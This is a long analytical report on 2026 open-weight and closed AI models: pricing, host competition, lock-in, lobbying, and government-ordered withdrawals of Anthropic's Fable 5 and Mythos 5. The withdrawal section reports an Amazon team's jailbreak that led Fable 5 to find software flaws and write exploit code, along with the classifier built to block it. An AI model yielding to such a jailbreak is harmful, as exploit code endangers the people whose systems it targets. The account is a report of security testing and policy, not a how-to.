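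The largest models are even harder to run. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 chips. At the H200 server's rate of $1.50 per chip an hour, 64 chips would cost about $70,000 a month. By contrast, a compressed version of Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, fits on a single B300 chip.

Some organisations have good reasons other than price to self-host, such as keeping confidential data on their own machines or running a model they have changed. *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (ramiroez, 2026) reports that in August, Amazon's service for hosting customers' own models accepted none of the five leading open-weight families, so a company with a fine-tuned copy of Kimi K3 had to look for another host or rent the chips itself.

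### How much buyers could save by switching

The best-known estimate of the possible savings is in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Nagle and Yue combined benchmark scores with daily prices and token counts collected between May and September 2025 from OpenRouter, a marketplace that handled about 1% of the market. Closed models accounted for 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and 96% of the spending. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with 23 cents for open models, which scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science.

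Nagle and Yue then looked, week by week, for closed models that had an open rival with both a higher score and a lower price. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for instance, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding at about a tenth of the price, but was used far less. The researchers calculated what customers would have saved by moving all such work to the better open model, using four benchmarks and three rules for choosing the replacement. Total spending would have fallen by 57% to 80%, with a middle value of 70.6%. The middle value would mean saving $24.8 billion a year in a market worth $35.1 billion in 2025. Other estimates of the market's size gave savings of between $20 billion and $48 billion.

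The study shows convincingly that many customers were paying for something other than benchmark scores and price. The $24.8 billion is much less certain:

- It relies on a platform with 1% of the market to represent the rest. Nagle and Yue think this makes their estimate cautious, since OpenRouter's users have already chosen a service that makes switching easy.
- It compares prices per token, not per finished task. This weakens the result but doesn't overturn it, because an average open model that used four times as many tokens would still have cost half as much.
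- Customers could have made some of the same savings by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model, as Nagle and Yue acknowledge.
- It leaves out the cost of switching.

Nagle and Yue could not measure why buyers did not switch to open models, but they list possible reasons, some sensible and some mistaken. Companies had tuned their instructions and software to one model's habits, benchmarks may miss qualities such as reliability, and a large supplier gives the customer someone to hold responsible. Among the mistaken reasons, Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* reports Nagle's view that some managers wrongly believe an open model will make their private data public. Nagle also advises the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, as its chief economist. Nagle's post for the foundation, *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in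 the AI Era* (2025), called open models "economically indispensable". Nagle and Yue's paper gives a more modest picture of their value at the time, estimating that users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year if open models had vanished.

Many buyers have switched since then. Tunguz puts the open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter at 69% in a 2026 snapshot. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* puts it at 36% of tokens and nearly 9% of spending in July, for a service that handles requests from live business applications. The discount on the strongest open models also seems to have shrunk. In September Mozilla found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader, which scored three points higher, and 30% as much as Fable 5, which scored two points higher. In 2025 open models cost about 12% as much as closed ones on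 average, although that average included many smaller models. A typical buyer who switches now would therefore probably save less than 70% of the bill.

### Who pays to train a free model

Customers who rent an open-weight model from an independent host pay for chips, power and the host's margin, but may pay nothing towards training. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) explains that the usual approach to open-source software doesn't transfer to large AI models, because training them takes huge amounts of hardware and electricity as well as the labour that volunteers can donate. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its cost to developers over the same period. Companies that release weights must therefore be counting on later gains or using money from elsewhere.

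Cloud and chip companies have the clearest reason to pay for open models, and are probably their most secure source of money. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, and Alibaba can win customers for its cloud. Amazon gave away Ergo in 2026, a year after the head of its cloud business said he would not give away a model that had cost billions to build, according to RedMonk. A vice president in Amazon's chip division said that no American company of Amazon's reputation was offering an open-weight model, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). Amazon earns money when customers run Ergo on its cloud, where the model also serves as an advertisement for Amazon's chips. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) reports that the licence restricts resale by companies with more than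 $20 million in annual revenue, which protects that income from large rival hosts. With a profit of $20.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Amazon can afford to continue for as long as it thinks free models bring in business.

Advertising pays for Meta's and Google's open models. The income is large and steady, but neither company's main business depends on releasing weights, so either could stop if its strategy changed. Meta never published the weights of Behemoth, its largest Llama model, and at first kept its successor, Muse Spark, closed. However, an open version of Muse Spark appears in Amazon's December comparison.

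Chinese developers also benefit from state support, including an $8 billion national investment fund for AI. It is unclear how much they depend on it, and Artzi thinks outsiders probably can't separate the companies' own money from subsidies. The support looks secure as long as open models serve the government's industrial goals, but it could shrink quickly if those goals changed or training costs rose too far.

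Investors are the least secure source of funding for companies such as Moonshot that have no larger business to fall back on. Investors expect future profits, but anyone who can download a company's best model has less reason to pay that company for it. OpenAI and Anthropic also rely on investors, but they can charge for models that nobody else can host without their permission. Moonshot protects some of its income with the release delays and hosting clause described earlier, and K3's licence is stricter than K2's.

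## Competition between suppliers and the cost of switching

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can host the model and sell access to it. Customers can then compare hosts on price, speed and reliability. If one host charges much more than it spends on chips, power and staff, another can undercut it. Closed models can also be sold through several companies, as Claude is through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic still controls the terms.

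### Many hosts for one model

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted 27 hosting firms in early 2025 and 90 by late that year, with more than 20 offering some of the same models. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. (Two of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft and one works partly at Amazon, and both companies sell hosting.)

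Prices have kept falling since. OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, written by the head of insights at the OpenRouter marketplace, gives an average price of 77 cents per million tokens in January 2025 and 14 cents in late September 2026. About 77% of requests on OpenRouter go to models with more than one host.

Competition between hosts is far from perfect, however. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when a host cuts its price for a model by 1%, customers send it only slightly more than 1% more tokens. The increase would be much larger if customers saw hosts as interchangeable. A host that cuts its price by 10% earns about the same revenue for processing more tokens, so it has little short-term reason to cut prices. The estimate comes from day-to-day price changes, and customers may respond more strongly over several months.

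Hosts are also hard to compare by list price. OpenRouter's customers paid 43% to 89% less than list prices for three popular open-weight models, mainly because of discounts on repeated input, and the host with the lowest list price often wasn't the cheapest. Licences that restrict large hosts, as Kimi K3's does, can also keep prices up. Prices should fall closest to the cost of computing when a model has a permissive licence, as GLM-5.2 does.

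Closed developers lose the most pricing power on routine work. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, calculates that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens go to models below the frontier. The six most popular of these deliver about 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. On Vercel's gateway for business software, Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April 2026 to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. The change was concentrated in consumer products such as personal assistants.

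Closed developers have responded with cheap models of their own. OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model accounted for 85% of the volume OpenAI added on Vercel's gateway in July. The average price per token on the gateway fell 13.6% that month because customers chose cheaper models. Developers hardly changed their list prices, so the average would have stayed flat if customers had kept using the same mix of models as in June.

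### Where price competition stops

In July, Anthropic received 65% of the spending on Vercel's gateway for 30% of the tokens. Its tokens cost 4.4 times as much, on average, as those of other developers, and it received more than 80% of the money spent on coding agents. Vercel concludes that buyers first decide how capable a model must be for the task, then compare prices among models at that level. A cheap DeepSeek model therefore puts little pressure on the price of Claude Opus. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were the first open-weight models to take a noticeable share of the more demanding work.

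At the frontier, most of the price pressure comes from other closed models. Anthropic's share of what OpenRouter's customers spent on Anthropic and OpenAI combined fell from about 80% at the start of 2026 to about half by September. Anthropic's cheaper models also compete with its more expensive ones. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that nine in ten teams using Fable 5 on Vercel's gateway cut back in August, and that more of them moved to Opus 5, at about half the price, than to other models.

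Chips and data centres also limit competition. Free weights let many firms become hosts, but they all have to buy or rent computing power from a much smaller group of suppliers. If chips are scarce, their owners can raise the rent and keep much of what customers would have saved. During one shortage, the 15 worst-affected hosts on OpenRouter completed as few as 18% of attempted requests, while OpenRouter completed 97.3% overall by trying other hosts. Having several hosts protects a customer when one runs short, but would help much less if they all did. The largest cloud companies also host both closed and open-weight models, so they earn money whichever kind customers prefer.

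### Lock-in

A customer is locked in when switching suppliers would take so much money or work that it stays despite a better offer. Some of the work is retesting prompts, the instructions a company writes for a model. A bank that has spent months adjusting its prompts until one model sorts complaints correctly has to test them again with a new one. The bank's software may also depend on the supplier's tools for searching files or running code, and its documents and conversation histories may be on the supplier's servers. A fine-tuned version of a closed model is especially hard to replace, because the customer never receives its weights and has to train another model from the original examples.

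Open weights remove only some switching costs. A customer can take a fine-tuned copy of Kimi K3 to any host willing to run it and keep the same prompts. But moving from Kimi to DeepSeek requires the same kind of testing as moving from Claude to GPT. A host can also lock customers in with its own storage and tools, even if the model is free.

An alternative can hold down a supplier's price even if no customer switches. If the two models do the job equally well, the most the current supplier can charge is roughly:

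highest monthly price = monthly price of the alternative + switching cost ÷ months the customer plans ahead

Suppose an open-weight model would do a firm's work for $10,000 a month, switching would cost $60,000, and the firm plans a year ahead. The current supplier can charge up to $15,000 a month before the firm has a reason to leave. If the firm redesigns its software so that switching costs only $6,000, the limit drops to $10,500. The firm doesn't switch as long as the supplier stays within the limit, so usage figures can understate the effect of open models. But an open-weight model that can't do the work doesn't limit the price.

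Estimates of how often customers switch models depend on the sample. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others sent over 90% of their work to one model. Developers using gateways in 2026 switched much more often. According to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*, three in four teams had left a model within a month of its peak, and six in ten of the teams that moved chose another developer's model. Clubic notes that easy switching is the main reason to use Vercel's gateway. Changing models there takes one line of code, although prompts may still need rewriting and testing.

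### Usage and revenue shares

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of usage on OpenRouter fell from 55% in January 2026 to 33% in June, according to Dawn. Open-weight models passed half of all tokens on Vercel's gateway in August. The table combines OpenRouter's own data with three of Vercel's monthly reports, including *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Vercel's September figures come from Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

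| Period in 2026 | Platform | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Vercel | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | Vercel | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | Vercel | 56% | 14% |
| September | Vercel | 71% | 23% |
| Late September | OpenRouter | 60% | 26% |

The August figures imply that a token from a closed model cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open-weight model. Part of the jump from July to August may come from a change in counting. Vercel's figures up to July included only four Chinese developers hosting their own models, and its figure for April later rose from 11% to 13%. Vercel also values all usage at list prices, so its spending shares do not account for private discounts.

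Gateways like these are a poor guide to the whole market. Nagle and Yue estimate OpenRouter's share at about 1%, and developers who want to switch models frequently are the most likely to use a gateway. Gateway data also exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude through a subscription, and companies that buy directly from a developer or cloud provider. YipitData, which sells market data, found that token prices fell 44% on OpenRouter in the second half of 2025 but only about 20% at the largest cloud companies.

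Token counts also give extra weight to agents, because they send long, repeated inputs. In late September, agents accounted for about 131 trillion of OpenRouter's weekly tokens and people for 18 trillion. A model that needs twice as many tokens for the same job also counts twice as much.

American closed models still lead in spending and ordinary use. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), based on American companies that use Ramp's payment service, shows that Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra took 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than in September. About 45% of those companies paid Anthropic and 41% paid OpenAI. In an earlier survey of large companies by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* cites an estimate that American models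 had 81% of the market for app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. In early December, however, they had only 19% of tokens on OpenRouter.

Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway may be falling quickly. Kitson puts it at 64% in August, but Clubic's summary of Vercel's November report puts it at about 32%, with OpenAI at about 15%. A drop this large and fast could reflect a new way of counting as well as lost business.

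### The July 2026 letter

The argument about competition became a public campaign on 24 July 2026. Kimi K3 had appeared the week before, and American officials were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against such limits in his first post on X. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes the letter as "shepherded by Microsoft". It lists no individual authors.

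Nvidia's original version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had 25 signatories. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and Amazon had signed by 2 August, when Willison counted 235 names. The copy on Microsoft's website (2026) listed more than 270 by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign. Almost every group of signatories has something to gain from open weights.

| Group | Among the first 25 | Among those who joined later | Commercial interest |
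|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and server makers | Nvidia, Dell | AMD, Intel | Sell hardware to more organisations that run models |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Microsoft, IBM | Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI | Sell computing for models they didn't have to train |
| Developers of open-weight models | Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI | Nous Research | Stay free to release their models |
| Makers of software that uses AI | Box, Replit, ServiceNow | Notion, Zoom | Pay less for models and depend less on one supplier |
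| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | General Catalyst | Own shares in start-ups that build or use open models |
| Developers of leading closed models | None | OpenAI, Google | Also release open-weight models; Google sells cloud hosting |

The Linux Foundation and Mozilla, two non-profits that promote open software, were also among the first 25.

The signatories argue that open weights create competition among model developers and "across cloud chips, applications, and services". They add that open weights let customers avoid depending on one provider and keep control of their data and adapted models. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, which would also bring business to several signatories.

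The evidence on prices supports the letter's claim about hosting and routine applications. Its claim about chips is less certain. A chipmaker can adapt an open-weight model to its own hardware without the developer's help, which could benefit Nvidia's rivals. But wider use of open models can also increase demand for Nvidia's chips. The signatories warn about dependence on a few closed models but don't discuss dependence on a few chipmakers and cloud companies.

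### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry, or part of it, shapes regulation to its own advantage. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, see this danger in OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings about powerful open-weight models. Rules that make it difficult to release weights would remove some of the two companies' cheapest competitors. OpenAI later signed the letter, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only company still defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on.

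Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous abilities a public good and agreed that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He argued that banning American companies from using open-weight models would protect AI developers from competition but do little about misuse, because criminals and hostile states are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

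Amodei's rejection of the policy that would have helped Anthropic most directly is a good answer to the accusation that the company wants a ban. It is a weaker answer to the broader charge, because Anthropic supports tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests. The first two would slow its Chinese competitors, and the tests could be harder for open-weight models to pass because users can remove their safeguards. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

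A company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, so its motives don't settle whether the rule is good. Independent tests are more helpful, and British and American government testers, who sell no models, have also found that open-weight models are acquiring serious hacking skills a few months after closed ones. Their results support Anthropic's factual concern but don't show that its preferred policies would work. Nvidia's claims need the same scrutiny.

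### Whether free models undercut frontier research

Some people have the opposite worry, that free models will take away the revenue that pays for better ones. A frontier developer can charge a high price only until a cheaper model does the job well enough. If it spends $600 million on a model and an open-weight rival catches up in three months, the developer has to earn $200 million a month above running costs to recover the money by then. With a six-month lead, it needs $100 million a month. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because sales don't stop the day a rival catches up, but it shows why the length of the lead matters to investors.

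Demand for AI is growing, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the investment in it. Fortune (2026) reports that this investment equals about 2% of GDP a year and depends on businesses either paying more for smarter models or using enormous amounts of them. Ramp found that the average price per token fell 21% in a month. After a drop of that size, customers have to use about 27% more tokens to keep total spending level. In October, the businesses in Ramp's data spent only 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens than in September and 0.5% more on Anthropic's.

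Open models are only partly responsible for this pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced cheaper models, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is quickly gaining business customers. Ramp also finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. This concentration helps protect the two companies while those customers need frontier models, but makes them vulnerable if even a few large buyers decide that an open-weight model is good enough. There is little sign so far that free models have stopped frontier research, and investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Axios.

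People also disagree about whether slower investment would be a loss. Amodei and more than 1,300 other employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July to support tools for deliberately pacing frontier development. Someone who shares their concerns might accept lower spending on frontier research, but a price war could also lead developers to spend less on safety.

A large company can release a free model to weaken its rivals or, like Amazon, to increase use of its cloud services. Customers gain from the low price, but a smaller developer with no cloud or chip business may be unable to compete with a free product.

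Open weights make it harder for a developer to raise prices later. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that DeepSeek significantly raised the API prices of its latest flagship models in August. Where a developer has published the weights under a permissive licence, customers can respond to a price rise by moving to another host. This protection does not extend to the next model if the developer keeps it closed. Customers can keep using the old one, but at the current pace of progress it could be well behind the frontier within months.

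## Who can cut off access

Customers can suddenly lose access to a hosted model, even if they have paid for it and followed the rules. The developer may withdraw it, or a government may order the developer to. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, then the most powerful model on general sale, three days after its release.

### How customers lose a hosted model

Developers close accounts that they suspect of misuse. OpenAI explains in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that a flagged conversation can lead it to review the customer's other conversations, to tell persistent attackers from security professionals who ask similar questions. Customers can also lose access because of who owns them. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional block on China and other "adversarial" countries to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities from those countries.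 A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Europe could therefore lose its account without having broken any rule on use. Anthropic's stated reason was that authoritarian governments can force such companies to share data or help their intelligence services. An executive expected the rule to cost Anthropic "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

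A price rise also cuts off access for anyone who can't pay it. When Fable 5 came back in July, Anthropic told subscribers that they could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for a week, after which they would have to buy credits. Users complained, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic extended subscribers' access to 12 July.

Developers also retire old models. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* describes how Anthropic removed two Claude models from its API in June 2026, so customers had to switch any software that used them to another model or let it break. Developers normally give notice before retiring a model (AI Central mentions 60 days) and offer a newer one, but a government order may come without either.

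### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available.

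The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the administration. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says officials also thought some of the organisations using Mythos were too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms provider.

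Anthropic disputed the importance of the jailbreak. In its own tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result. But *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Théodore Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the Amazon document misleading for much the same reason. If they were right, the order did little for security, because people could get the same help from models still on sale.

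The order applied only to foreigners because it relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign people. Under American rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country also counts as an export. Christakis argues that the government had no equally quick way to stop Americans from using an American model at home. It had reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily for everyone, but Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company resisted. Nationality is a poor test of danger, since the order covered a French security team protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. Reddie points out that it is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export, because the weights never leave the United States.

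A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had suddenly lost Fable (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The founder of a music start-up told Dawn that losing it made him realise "it's almost like a drug". National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that American businesses were exposed too, especially those whose software automatically switches to the newest model. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* probably exaggerates in saying that the order shut down government and private projects all over the world. Fable had been on sale for three days and the previous model was still available, so few organisations can have come to rely on it for essential work, though the same order a year after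 release would have done far more damage.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos access for its partners abroad.

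By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. It blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding work more often. Anthropic passed that work to the weaker Opus 4.8, so customers got back a more restricted Fable. Anthropic also agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on the release of future models and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. The government could therefore cut off customers' access to Fable again.

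### Government approval of GPT-5.6 customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's first concession. At the government's request, it offered the new models to only about 20 organisations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government customers' names and the government responded. The government was worried about hacking, although OpenAI's tests had put the strongest version, Sol, below the company's own "Critical" danger level.

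The administration allowed a wider release after more tests and meetings, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. OpenAI opened the models to everyone on 9 July, so most customers waited 13 days for models they had never had access to. This was a much smaller disruption than the loss of Fable.

OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said it shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from businesses, defenders and partners abroad. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. It is hard to know how voluntary the arrangement was, because OpenAI knew that Anthropic had reportedly resisted a similar request and then received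 an order.

A presidential order of 2 June had called for a voluntary system of government testing, but agencies hadn't built it yet. Critics said the government was improvising a licensing system instead. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, complained that it had no consistent rules. Without published criteria or an appeal, a company that the government turned down couldn't find out what it had to change. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process.

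### What a downloaded copy protects

Open weights would have helped in all of these cases, but how much depends largely on whether the user runs the model or rents it from a host.

| Event | Closed model | Open-weight model on a rented host | Open-weight model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban or regional block | Access ends | The user can look for another host | The model keeps running |
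| Price rise | The user pays more or leaves | The user can look for a cheaper host | Only hardware, power and staff costs matter |
| Retirement | Access ends on the developer's date | Access lasts while some host finds the model worth running | The user decides when to stop |
| Government order | Access ends | A host in another country may continue | Officials can ban its use but can't recall every copy |
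| No new releases | The user keeps the old model until its retirement | The old model falls behind | The old model falls behind |

A self-hosted copy keeps working, but it has no built-in information about events after its training, and the owner has to fine-tune it to correct a fault. These limits may not matter to an organisation that only needs to sort letters, but they will matter to one that defends a network against attackers who use newer models.

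Running the copy also requires chips. A compressed version of Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model, runs on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, as rakuten-junliu confirms in *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*. A government without such machines has to rent them, often from abroad. The United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI figures that Nolan cites.

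Hardware can be the weak point even when nobody interferes with a model's weights. In 2025, Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) presents the episode as a warning about China's influence, but notes that it also shows Washington's.

Finally, users depend on someone to publish the next model. AI Central argues that Meta's decision to release Muse Spark without its weights in April 2026 did little harm, because five other major developers were still publishing theirs. That is a good reason not to build everything on one company's models. But several of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, and the Chinese government could restrict them all at once. It is reportedly considering export controls on their most advanced weights.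 Colville, in *AI Under Heaven*, thinks Xi Jinping's July speech on open source was worded vaguely enough to let China withhold frontier models. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, expects China to stay open "for now".

### Does open supply free a country?

The June order alarmed Europe most. The European Union gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside, and its leading AI developer, France's Mistral, is behind the American companies. Politicians from several parties and countries said the United States had used a "kill switch". Christakis replies that Washington wasn't targeting Europe, since Americans lost the models too and the administration seemed content with that. This is convincing about the motive, but a European hospital is just as exposed to a decision in Washington that has nothing to do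 with Europe.

A country that can't afford to train a frontier model can adapt someone else's. In March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten (2026) announced Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest high-performance model, developed under the government programme GENIAC. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the model's configuration files showed Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Another GENIAC model, by the Japanese company Abeja, uses Alibaba's Qwen.

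Singapore's national AI programme makes Sea-Lion, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. In November 2025, the programme replaced Meta's model with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the base, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The change gave Sea-Lion the best score among open models of under 200 billion parameters on a test of those languages. It also shows that a country can change its supplier if it has its own data and tests. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes a later version built on a newer Qwen model. But Singapore still relies heavily on the base model. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, while the extra training for Sea-Lion used 100 billion, about 0.3% as many.

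Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba can take these models back. Sharma argues that the danger comes from everything around the weights, and compares it with China's sale of telephone networks. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power. In the United States, Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from the country's networks, but approved costs grew to $4.98 billion.

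The comparison is only partly right so far. Replacing a phone network means sending engineers to thousands of masts, whereas Sharma says moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. She calls the present dependence shallow and thinks it will deepen if a country's engineers, software and adapted models all rely on one family of Chinese models. There are early signs of an attempt to encourage this. DeepSeek has designed a number format for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on the day it came out.

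China also has a new diplomatic channel for its models. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) puts downloads of Qwen models at nearly one billion and argues that this reach strengthens China's bid to lead the writing of international AI rules. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) also lists prestige and influence among China's motives, alongside lower training costs and undercutting American companies. Homeland Security Newswire warns that an institution able to spread a resource "can also meter it". WAICO can't meter weights that people have already downloaded, but members could come to depend on it for training, computing or early access to new models.

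Open supply therefore protects a country from a sudden shutdown but leaves it dependent on others for chips and new models. This is an improvement because it gives the country time. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights tomorrow, Rakuten and AI Singapore would keep their current models and could move to Amazon's Ergo for the next version. Ergo trails the best closed models by roughly three months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro does. They would then depend on an American company for new releases, but could keep running the models they already had without its permission.

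Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, suggests that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models and form alliances with like-minded countries, since closing a gap of a few percentage points may not justify a race. Her advice is sensible for routine public services but less suitable for cyber defence, where a small advantage can decide whether the defender or the attacker finds a flaw first.

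### The argument about concentrated power

Supporters of open weights want to stop a few companies and governments from deciding who can use advanced AI. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that open models end the dependence that "lets one government switch off national capability overnight", and let universities and smaller countries build without a foreign gatekeeper. The withdrawal of Fable strongly supports this view. One government removed it worldwide on undisclosed evidence, reportedly after a ninety-minute ultimatum.

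Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, told Fortune that sovereignty over AI is "a question of democracy" and that no country should be able to use the technology to dominate others. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. Such a group could gain sovereignty without open weights by training a closed model that its members control together.

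Critics of release argue that it also empowers people who will do harm. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warns that a model released because of a badly drawn safety limit spreads worldwide, and that malicious groups anywhere can adapt it for cyberattacks or to design biological weapons. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that anyone with enough computing power can use open weights for attacks. On the day the controls on Fable ended, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If the comparison is right, few people would want such models published, but the US government allowed Fable back on sale worldwide the next morning.

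Much of this disagreement comes from people having different models in mind. Criminals gain little from a model that translates Malay or sorts invoices, while a country gains a good deal from being able to keep using it. An open model that can break into company networks by itself gives hostile governments the same independence as friendly ones. China already makes the strongest open-weight models, so open releases matter less to its own military than to states and armed groups that couldn't train such a model themselves.

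Access to chips also limits how far open weights can spread power. A state with large data centres can run thousands of copies of a model for every one that a small country can run. Publishing the weights ends the developer's monopoly on the model but doesn't change this gap in computing power. A lack of chips also restrains small criminal groups, although one copy may be enough to find a way into a hospital's poorly protected computer network.

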